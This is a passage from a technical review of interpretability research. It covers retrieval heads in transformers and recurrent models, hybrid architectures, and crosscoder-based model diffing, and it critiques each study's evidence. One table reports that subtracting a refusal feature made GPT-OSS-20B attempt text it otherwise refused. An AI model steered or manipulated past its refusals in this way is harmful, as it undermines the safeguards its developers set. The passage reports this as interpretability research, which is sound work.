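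The comparison has a serious flaw. For the base model, the clean prompts contained answers in its own style and the corrupted prompts contained answers in the thinking model's style. For the thinking model, the researchers swapped the styles. A head that responds to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem" could therefore seem to emerge even if training hadn't changed it. Park and colleagues also don't report how much the circuits vary between repeated searches on one model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found large variation between such searches.

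Ablation should show whether the new heads matter. Park and colleagues removed about five to ten of these heads at a time from two distilled models and compared the effect with that of removing heads in the base model's circuit or in a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

| Heads ablated | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
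| Emergent | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Base model's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| TriviaQA circuit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, ablating the emergent heads lowered the AIME score by one problem, and ablating heads from the base model's circuit lowered the AMC score more than ablating the emergent heads did. In the larger model, ablating the emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems, but so did ablating heads from the base model's circuit. AIME has only 30 problems, so neither change is good evidence of what the heads do.

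Park and colleagues also scaled the outputs of a set of GRPO's emergent heads in the base model. Multiplying them by 1.3 raised accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 56% to 60%, but halving them raised it to 63%. If these heads were responsible for GRPO's improvement on MATH, weakening them should have lowered the score.

Fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a network, so a "new" head either does something new or is one the search has only now detected. For example, the additional heads in Goat-7B's larger circuit already improved Llama-7B's accuracy with the original weights. To tell the two possibilities apart, a researcher could give both models the same text, repeat the search in each, and then copy the candidate heads' weights into the base model.

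## Why do recurrent models trail transformers on some benchmarks?

A recurrent model and a transformer, each with about 8 billion parameters, can score almost the same on ARC and HellaSwag but differ by 17 points on MMLU. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) found this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. Their models had the same training data and tokenizer, so the architecture is the most likely cause. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, argue that such gaps come from a few heads that retrieve information from the prompt. They tested this by moving part of a transformer into a recurrent model.

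### What a fixed-size state can hold

A transformer stores vectors for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the prompt. Mamba belongs to a family of recurrent models called state space models. Each layer keeps a state $s_t$ of fixed size and updates it at every token:

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, and $B_t$ controls what it writes into the state. The layer's output is $C_t s_t$ plus a direct contribution from the current input, so $C_t$ controls what the layer reads from the state.

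Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for any such model. Suppose it reads a random string of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ and then has to repeat it. Once it has finished reading, all its information about the string is in the state. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the model can produce at most $|S|$ different copies, while there are $D^L$ possible strings. Therefore

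$$P(\text{error}) \geq 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

and reliable copying needs a state of roughly $L \log_2 D$ bits.

This limit is too high to explain errors on ordinary prompts. The published dimensions of Waleffe's Mamba-2 model imply a state of roughly 59 million numbers across its 56 layers. A prompt of 4,096 tokens from its vocabulary of 256,000 contains at most about 74,000 bits, so the state could hold it many times over. The difficulty must therefore lie in what the model learns to write into the state and read back out. The model has to select what to keep before it processes the question.

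An experiment by Jelassi and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained small models to find a short sequence in a string and output the tokens that followed it. When the short sequence was given after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those it was trained on, while transformers lost little accuracy. When the short sequence was given first, Mamba handled longer strings perfectly, because it could ignore everything that didn't match.

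### Recall in ordinary text

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this weakness matters when a model predicts normal text. If a passage contains "Hakuna Matata! It means no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata, it means no", a model can predict "worries" by looking back, which is called associative recall. The paper counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the passage, and that pair was rare in the training data. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text.

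They compared transformers with several architectures that replace attention with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using mostly fixed weights. For each one they calculated how much of the difference in loss came from recall tokens:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\Delta \ell_{\text{recall}} \cdot |T_{\text{recall}}|}{\Delta \ell \cdot |T|}$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in average loss and $|T|$ the number of tokens. The results for a 125-million-parameter transformer and a 158-million-parameter model called Hyena show how this works:

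| Tokens | Share of text | Transformer's loss | Hyena's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6.4% | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.84 |
| Other | 93.6% | 2.52 | 2.51 | −0.01 |
| All | 100% | 2.40 | 2.45 | 0.05 |

Multiplying 0.84 by 6.4% gives about 0.05, the whole gap. On average across the models, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap. For convolutions without gating, the share was only about 40%, and these models also did worse on other tokens.

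This share shows where in the text the models differ, but not which of their parts cause the difference. Arora and colleagues tested a remedy by adding input-dependent operations, such as attention restricted to repeated token pairs, to fewer than 10% of a convolutional model's layers. This closed more than 80% of the gap on recall tokens.

Earlier synthetic tests did not reveal the problem because each prompt contained only one question and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Gated convolutions solved these tests perfectly. The *Zoology* version uses a large vocabulary and several questions per prompt at varying distances, and distinguishes the architectures much better.

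Jelassi and colleagues found a similar gap between Pythia and Mamba models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They gave each model a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had at least 70 entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

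### Why MMLU involves retrieval

MMLU's usual format tests retrieval from the prompt as well as knowledge. The prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model has to give the letter of the correct one. Evaluations on ARC and HellaSwag usually compare the probabilities of the full answer texts instead, so the model doesn't have to connect an answer to its label.

Waleffe's results at two amounts of training text fit this distinction only in part:

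| Test | Transformer, 1.1 trillion tokens | Mamba-2, 1.1 trillion | Transformer, 3.5 trillion | Mamba-2, 3.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five benchmarks scored on answer text | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 38.3% | 28.9% | 45.7% | 47.3% |
| MMLU, five examples in the prompt | 46.3% | 29.2% | 50.1% | 48.7% |

After the shorter training, Mamba-2 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, despite slightly better results on the other benchmarks. With about three times as much text, the gap with five examples shrank from 17 points to 1.4, and Mamba-2 led with none. A recurrent model can therefore learn the letter format, but it needs more training. Waleffe and colleagues found that training on more text didn't solve the phone-book task, which requires the model to remember many exact details.

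### Two heads in a pruned Llama

Bick and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that MMLU depends on. They removed layers one at a time from the end of the network. Scores on six benchmarks that they class as tests of knowledge fell steadily, but MMLU stayed stable until they removed layer 17. They kept the first 18 of the 32 layers as a minimal model, then removed all but one head from each of its last two layers:

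| Heads left in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One in each layer | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the one in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the one in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| None | 25.6% | 39.2% |

The head in layer 16 is a gather head, which collects information from each whole answer option, including its letter, into the newline token at the end of that option. The head in layer 17 is an aggregate head. It attends from the last position of the prompt to these newline tokens, gives most weight to the one for the right option, and copies its information to the last position. Lieberum and colleagues had described similar heads in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters.

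To check this description, Bick and colleagues let the gather head attend only within an option and the aggregate head only to the newline tokens. MMLU accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that this route is enough to produce the answer letter.

It is less clear that MMLU mainly measures retrieval, as Bick and colleagues conclude from the pruned model's low knowledge scores. A model can't determine which option is correct by retrieval alone, so it still needs a lot of knowledge to score 66%. The pruned model may need the missing layers to turn that knowledge into probabilities for full answer texts, so removing them could lower its knowledge scores without removing the knowledge. Guessing would average about 33% on these six benchmarks, so a score of 39% had little room to fall when the researchers removed the two heads.

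A single head also matters much less in the complete model. Disabling ten of its retrieval heads lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 61.9%, and disabling twenty lowered it to 38.1%. Pruning had evidently removed other heads that could do some of the same work.

### From letters to key-value pairs

Bick and colleagues used a key-value task to test whether the two heads retrieve anything besides answer letters. The prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84" and asks for the value of one key. The pairs are invented, so the model can't know the answer from training. With 20 pairs, the complete Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.6%. Its score fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The aggregate head mattered more as the list grew.

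These results suggest that the same heads serve both tasks, but the paper's list of the 50 heads whose removal most affects the key-value task in Llama-3.1-8B includes neither of them, even though the aggregate head's score of 62% would put it sixth. The list may be for a different model. Every head on it is numbered below 24, while the heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B are numbered from 0 to 31. Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers also tested, has 24 heads per layer. Anyone repeating the ablations of the complete model should check which heads this ranking selected.

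### The same heads in recurrent models?

A state space model has no attention weights, but its recurrence can be rewritten as a matrix that gives the influence of each earlier token on each later one. Researchers can therefore look for gather and aggregate heads in recurrent models too. Bick and colleagues studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba design, and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model that Bick, Gu and others had earlier trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. They pruned both in the same way as Llama:

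| Minimal model | Gather heads | Aggregate heads | MMLU with both | Without gather heads | Without aggregate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 | 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 | 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% |

In the recurrent models, the heads' influence also spread more smoothly over neighbouring tokens instead of concentrating on the newlines. Bick and colleagues infer that a recurrent head retrieves less precisely, so the model needs several to match one attention head.

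The number of heads is weak evidence for this. A "head" in Falcon-Mamba is a single channel that outputs one number, while an attention head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs 128, so four channels are a much smaller part of the network than one attention head. The smoother patterns are better evidence, because imprecise retrieval would mix information from the wrong options into the answer.

The table also shows that neither recurrent model falls to chance when it loses only one type of head, so some information about the right letter must reach the answer by another route, even in the pruned models. Llamba's similarity to Llama is unsurprising because its layers were trained to imitate Llama's. Falcon-Mamba wasn't trained to imitate Llama, so it is better evidence that recurrent models develop this mechanism themselves.

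Zamba2-7B is a hybrid model, with both recurrent and attention layers. Bick and colleagues picked nine of its attention heads that mattered to MMLU and blocked them from passing information to the last token of the prompt, but left all the recurrent layers intact. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70%. On MMLU, this hybrid relies on attention to bring information to the last token, although blocking nine other attention heads as a control would have made the result more convincing.

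### Beyond MMLU

The key-value task provided a ranking of heads for ablation in complete models. Besides MMLU, Bick and colleagues tested GSM8K, SWDE (extracting facts from the text of web pages) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Model | Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | BIG-Bench Hard | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 68.1% | 27.3% | 90.8% | 45.1% | 68.5% |
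| | 20 | 38.1% | 9.4% | 79.5% | 29.2% | 64.8% |
| Zamba2-7B | 0 | 65.1% | 60.5% | 91.7% | 33.0% | 70.6% |
| | 20 | 57.3% | 27.6% | 75.1% | 28.9% | 67.5% |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 60.7% | not tested | 20.0% | 11.0% | 69.1% |
| | 20 | 59.0% | not tested | 18.6% | 11.4% | 68.6% |

Disabling certain attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowers its scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard much more than on the knowledge benchmarks. This is plausible, because solving a word problem requires the model to look up numbers and intermediate results in the text. But the ablation doesn't show how much of a gap between two models comes from a difference in this ability, because disabling useful heads can lower a score even if the weaker model is worse for another reason.

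Llamba lost very little when Bick and colleagues disabled its heads, which they take as a sign that it spreads retrieval over many weak heads. But Llamba scored only 20% on SWDE to begin with, so it had little retrieval ability to lose on that test. Their explanation is more persuasive on MMLU, where Llamba started at 60.7%.

The wording of a test can also change how much it depends on these heads. Bick and colleagues compared the ordinary ARC-Challenge, which scores the answer texts, with a version that asks the same questions in a chat. Disabling 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the ordinary score from 54.9% to 47.3% and the chat score from 84.3% to 49.3%. The loss was almost five times as large in the chat version, although both versions require the same scientific knowledge.

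### Moving a layer between architectures

For the transplant, Bick and colleagues built a special version of Llamba-8B. They trained each recurrent layer separately to reproduce the output of the matching Llama layer, always giving it the input that the Llama layer received. They then assembled the layers without training them together. The model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, compared with Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

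The researchers replaced one recurrent layer at a time with the original Llama layer and measured MMLU again, without further training. Most replacements had little effect or made the model worse. Layer 17 was the exception:

| Part taken from Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% |
| One aggregate head in layer 17 | 44% | 32% |
| Two aggregate heads in layer 17 | 50% | 50% |
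| All of layer 17 | 50% | 50% |
| The complete model | 67% | 100% |

This transplant moves the component itself, whereas the cross-model patching used to compare Llama-7B with its fine-tuned versions moves activations. The transplanted head therefore has to compute the answer from the recipient's own activations. The failed replacements serve as a control, showing that adding an attention layer in an arbitrary place doesn't help. Together, these results are strong evidence that poor aggregation caused about half of this model's deficit.

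The other half is still unexplained. The gather head in layer 16 was still recurrent when the researchers tested layer 17, so the aggregate heads may have received poor summaries. Replacing both layers together would test this. Small errors elsewhere could also add up, because each layer learned from Llama's activations but received slightly different ones in the assembled model.

Training the layers together would correct some of these errors. The released version of Llamba-8B was trained end to end in this way, and it reached 60.7% on MMLU without any attention heads. This closed about four fifths of the original 34-point gap, more than the transplant did, and left the released model about 7 points behind Llama. Most of the gap therefore came from the recipient's unfinished training. The transplant locates a weakness that a recurrent model can largely overcome on MMLU, but it doesn't show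 whether the remaining points come from the same heads.

### Ten heads after full training

A later study avoids much of this problem. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, ranked the heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much the model needed them for the key-value task. They kept the most important ones, replaced the others with recurrent components, and trained the whole model to imitate the original. They also trained a version with all 512 attention heads in the same way, which makes a fairer comparison than the original model because it controls for the effects of the training:

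| Benchmark | No attention heads | 10 heads | All 512 heads | Share of the gap closed by 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value retrieval | 13.2% | 99.0% | 99.4% | over 99% |
| SWDE | 27.7% | 71.1% | 75.3% | 91% |
| GSM8K | 25.1% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 87% |
| LAMBADA | 50.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 66% |
| MMLU | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.0% | 50% |

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to do without the earlier context. Scores on the knowledge benchmarks barely changed with the number of heads. In a second model with about 1.5 billion parameters, based on Qwen2.5, ten heads closed 99% of the gap on SWDE but only 44% on MMLU.

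These results strongly support the claim that most of the gap on SWDE and the key-value task comes from a few heads. The evidence is much weaker for MMLU, the benchmark Bick's team used to find the mechanism. Keeping 40 heads instead of 10 raised the first model's MMLU score only to 44.0%. The remaining heads may handle forms of retrieval that the key-value task doesn't involve, or do something other than retrieval.

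The choice of heads matters. A hybrid that kept all 96 attention heads in layers 1, 6 and 11 scored 50.9% on SWDE, 20 points lower than the hybrid with the ten selected heads. Bick and colleagues don't report a version with ten randomly chosen heads, which would be the closest control. They also found that five recurrent heads in a model with 20 attention heads still mattered greatly to the key-value task, so the attention heads didn't do all of the retrieval.

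When the recurrent components are trained alongside the attention heads, the rest of the network can adapt to having precise retrieval available. The result is therefore a good estimate of how much attention a new model needs, but it doesn't identify the faulty parts of a recurrent model trained without attention.

### One mechanism or two?

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) at first seem to contradict the claim that transformers and recurrent models share a mechanism. They trained small models from scratch on prompts such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right answer is 3. They corrupted the first "C", which removed the information needed to answer, and then restored the second layer's original input at a single position.

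If restoring the input at "3" repairs the answer, the first layer had already recorded there that 3 belongs to C. The second layer can then look it up, as in an induction circuit. If restoring the input repairs the answer only at the final "C", the first layer had moved the answer to that position. The table gives the probability of the right answer for the largest models of three types. Based combines short convolutions with linear attention, which uses less compute than standard attention and has a fixed-size state.

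| Model | Intact | Corrupted | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the final key (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The transformer and Based first link each key to its value, then look up that link in a later layer. Mamba appeared to do the whole task in one layer, which the researchers called direct retrieval. Bick and colleagues replied that small models trained on artificial data may not be representative. In their pretrained models, both architectures gathered information in one layer and aggregated it in a later one.

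Further tests by Arora, Rathi and colleagues reduced the disagreement. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had at least partly learned the task, the first layer's short convolution carried information about the key to the position of the *next* key. The state then used that information to retrieve the answer. Mamba therefore also links first and looks up later, but it does both in one layer. It showed a similar one-position shift on IOI.

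The data also affect how Mamba spreads a task across its layers. Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed a second task in which the number of tokens between a key and its value can vary. Without its short convolution, Mamba couldn't learn the original task, but it learned the new one well, using two layers much as a transformer does. This makes Bick's two-layer finding in pretrained models less surprising, since these distances often vary in natural text too.

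The two studies now agree that both architectures can collect related information first and retrieve it later. They differ on where this happens, and neither tested the other's models. Restoring activations at the newline tokens of an MMLU prompt in Falcon-Mamba would help show whether its aggregate channels depend on summaries that an earlier layer stored at those tokens.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

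Pure recurrent models still have trouble with exact recall. In the 2026 retraining experiment, the version of Llama-3.2-1B without attention heads scored 27.7% on SWDE, compared with 78.6% for the original. Larger states help, but the state size needed grows with the task. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how both the state and the token vectors have to grow as the vocabulary gets larger.

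Hybrids that combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers have closed much of the gap. Waleffe's team built one with 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 MLP layers. It beat the matching transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average, and led by 3.5 points on MMLU with five examples in the prompt. *Retrievit* (2026) found that hybrids needed less training data than either pure transformers or pure state space models to learn to retrieve short sequences from a prompt. Hybrids also performed better on prompts longer than those they were trained on.

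Attention's advantage also depends on the length of the prompt. *LT2* (2026) tested models with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, on finding a statement hidden in a long text. At 4,096 tokens, the recurrent models still worked reasonably well, but those with ordinary full attention did not. A transformer can attend to every earlier token, but its attention may stop working properly at distances longer than those in its training texts.

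*Retrievit* suggests that position also matters within the trained length. Transformers without explicit information about token position needed as much training data as state space models to learn the retrieval task. Some of the transformers' usual lead may therefore come from how they represent positions, and a comparison that changes only the attention layers would miss this effect.

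## Can differences be found without choosing the tests in advance?

Researchers measured recurrent models' weakness at retrieval with tests they had built for it, such as the phone-book task. Researchers build such tests only for differences they already suspect. Model diffing methods search for unsuspected differences, either in two models' activations or in the text they write. These methods usually produce a long list of candidates. Many concern style or refusals, but a candidate can help explain a capability gap only if it concerns something one model does better.

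### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It describes the activations of two models with a single set of features. Both models read the same text $x$. From their activations at a chosen layer, $h^A(x)$ and $h^B(x)$, the crosscoder computes a strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$. Nearly all of these strengths are zero on any one token. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the shared strengths:

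$$\hat h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A \qquad \hat h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Here $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$ are the directions that represent feature $j$ in the two models, and $b^A$ and $b^B$ are constants. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^A-\hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B-\hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the errors in reconstructing the activations. The last term is an L1 penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps the number of active features small.

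If a feature helps to rebuild only model B's activations, the penalty shrinks its vector in model A's decoder towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^B\| - \|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means the vectors are equally long. By the usual cut-offs, a feature is shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to A if it is below 0.1, and exclusive to B if it is above 0.9. A value above 0.9 means the vector in A is less than a fifth as long as the one in B.

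### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. The paper attributes these errors to two faults in the training loss.

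They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes $c$ to a model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs it as $u$. If no other feature is active, the loss is $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$, which is smallest at $u = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, a contribution of 2 in the chat model shrinks to 1, and a contribution of 1 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then has $\Delta_j = 1$ and looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also uses the concept, at half the strength.

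The other fault is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two features that are always active together, one for each model, instead of one feature for both. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so training doesn't favor the single shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

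To detect both faults, they took each chat-only feature and calculated how much of it best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a feature that really is exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. A high ratio in the part the crosscoder failed to rebuild is a sign of shrinkage, and a high ratio in the part it did rebuild is a sign of decoupling.

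They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, up to a fixed average number per token. A shared feature counts once toward this limit and a pair of exclusive features counts twice, so training now favors the shared feature. With this method, most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model passed both checks.

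A crosscoder still can't distinguish a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning from an old one that has started to respond to different text. An exclusive feature is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning added an ability.

### How much of the difference do the features carry?

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added chosen features from the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers to get a prediction. They used KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the chat model's own.

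Using all the features reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10. In those early tokens, the more exclusive half of the BatchTopK crosscoder's top 3,176 features reduced it by 50%, and the other half by 6%. This is good evidence that, once the artefacts are gone, $\Delta_j$ picks out features that matter to the divergence.

But the crosscoder missed a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to rebuild reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it rebuilt. The percentages cover only the differences that arise in the first half of the network, because the later layers came from the chat model in every run.

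The hybrids of base and thinking models were scored on correct answers, whereas this test measures similarity to the chat model's predictions, so a feature that makes the model open with "Sure!" would count as a success. Many of the chat-only features concern manners and respond to harmful requests, questions about the model's feelings, or requests for a joke. About 40% of them are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A few are closer to abilities, such as those that respond to false statements by the user or to a requested length.

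### What does +151.7% count?

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to explain why one chat model outranks another. They compared Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. They first trained a crosscoder directly on the pair and found no features exclusive to either model. They then trained two crosscoders, each on one of the chat models and their common base model, and found 113 features exclusive to the original chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version.

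Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sorted the features into 30 categories based on the texts that activated each feature most. Boughorbel and colleagues report that SimPO increased instruction following by 151.7%. This figure is the relative increase in the category's share of the exclusive features, from 1.79% to 4.49%, and not a measure of how well either model follows instructions.

The paper doesn't print the counts behind these shares, but they are easy to reconstruct, because all the percentages fit totals of 112 and 89 features. The share for instruction following rose from 2 out of 112 to 4 out of 89. Fisher's exact test, which compares two shares when the counts are small, gives a p-value of about 0.41, so the increase could easily be chance. Other headline figures have equally small counts behind them:

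| Category | Original | SimPO | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% |

Safety gained a single feature. Information processing lost three, but its share still rose because the total fell by more.

The labels and the crosscoders also add uncertainty. Boughorbel and colleagues don't report training a second crosscoder on the same pair of models, so it's unclear how much the counts would vary between runs.

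The paper's own leaderboard scores can be used to test whether the feature counts explain the gap. On LMArena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, in which a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. It also publishes ratings that correct for answer style.

| Category | Change in share of features | Change in Elo | Change in Elo, corrected for style |
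|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +151.7% | +12 | +8 |
| Code | −28.1% | +19 | +6 |
| Overall | – | +20 | +15 |

If the extra features caused the improvement, instruction following should have gained more than the average category. It gained less, with or without the correction. The rating for code rose even though its share of features fell. The researchers link a 12-point drop in mathematics after the correction to a 17.4% decline in "specialised capabilities". But that class has no category for mathematics and includes creative writing, whose rating rose by 26 points after the correction.

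These results don't support the claim that the feature counts explain the difference in ratings. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes. A better test would be to remove the four instruction-following features from the SimPO model and measure whether it obeys fewer instructions. The model could obey fewer even if both models had the same number of these features, since one feature may matter more than several others.

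### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders tend to find shared features, because a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this by reserving some features for each model. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$:

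$$\hat h^A = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B$$

A feature in $I_A$ has no vector in model B's decoder, so training can't turn it into a shared one. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but usually also produced more false alarms.

The researchers choose the size of the reserved sets in advance, using 5% of the dictionary in their main experiments. The number of exclusive features is therefore not evidence of how much two models differ, and even two identical models would have some.

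Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The two models in each pair split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched up stretches of text that both had processed. They then used a language model to describe the features, picked those with descriptions that looked concerning, and tested them by steering, adding and subtracting each feature's vector.

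| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts text it would otherwise refuse |

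For the first two features, the researchers steered each model on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. To steer the other model, they translated the feature's vector into that model's activations with a separately trained linear map. The ratings rose steadily in the model that had the feature but hardly changed in the other. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the other model lacks an equivalent direction, because the map could be inaccurate for rare concepts.

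The political alignment feature in Qwen appeared in all five crosscoders the researchers trained for this pair, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. More specific features, such as one for the political status of Hong Kong, appeared in only two or three. Most of the exclusive features had no meaningful effect on behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening.

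They also caution that a feature exclusive to one model doesn't mean the other lacks the concept. Llama may know just as much about the Chinese Communist Party's positions as Qwen but represent them differently.

The copyright feature shows why refusal and ability need separate tests. Subtracting it stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing, but in most cases the model then invented text instead of reciting the protected work. The feature controls whether the model attempts the recitation, so if another model recited the work correctly, removing this refusal would close little of the gap between them.

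None of the features in these examples concerns a capability, possibly because the researchers were looking for safety problems. Searching the same dictionaries for features that respond to arithmetic or code might produce different candidates.

### Comparing word probabilities

Some methods don't need the models' activations. An early example, *Model-diff* (2024), samples texts to which one model assigns high probability and compares the two models' predictions on them. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead starts from existing text and looks for groups of words that one model predicts better than the other.

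They represent each word by a vector of 770 numbers. A separate language model supplies 768 of these, which describe the word and its context, and the other two are the probabilities that the compared models gave to the word:

$$x_w = [\,e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}\,]$$

A sparse autoencoder with 3,000 features then sorts the words into groups. It might otherwise ignore the two probabilities among so many other numbers, so the researchers scale them up to 70% of the vector's total magnitude. They keep a feature if the median difference between the two probabilities is above 0.1, or if one probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other. Another language model labels the groups.

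Tjuatja and Neubig applied this to about 80 million words from websites, books, code and academic papers. The table also gives each model's perplexity per word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Models compared | Perplexity | Examples of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | 9.86 and 8.77 | The larger model predicts bibliographies, vernacular and unusual spellings better |
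| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 9.86 and 13.91 | The chat version predicts conversational phrases better |
| Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B | 9.86 and 9.80 | Llama predicts quotation marks and tabs better, OLMo commas and semicolons |

The number of features is a poor measure of the overall gap between two models. Llama and OLMo have almost the same perplexity, but comparisons between these families produced the most features. The chat version has much worse perplexity than the base model, yet it was ahead on 17 of the 26 features. It probably does worse on many kinds of text that don't form a recognisable group.

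To check whether the differences also appear in the models' own writing, the researchers generated 500 texts each from Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B and counted eight kinds of string. Six of the eight differences were significant in the predicted direction at the 5% level. Three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests: tabs and "https" were more common in Llama's texts, and commas were more common in OLMo's.

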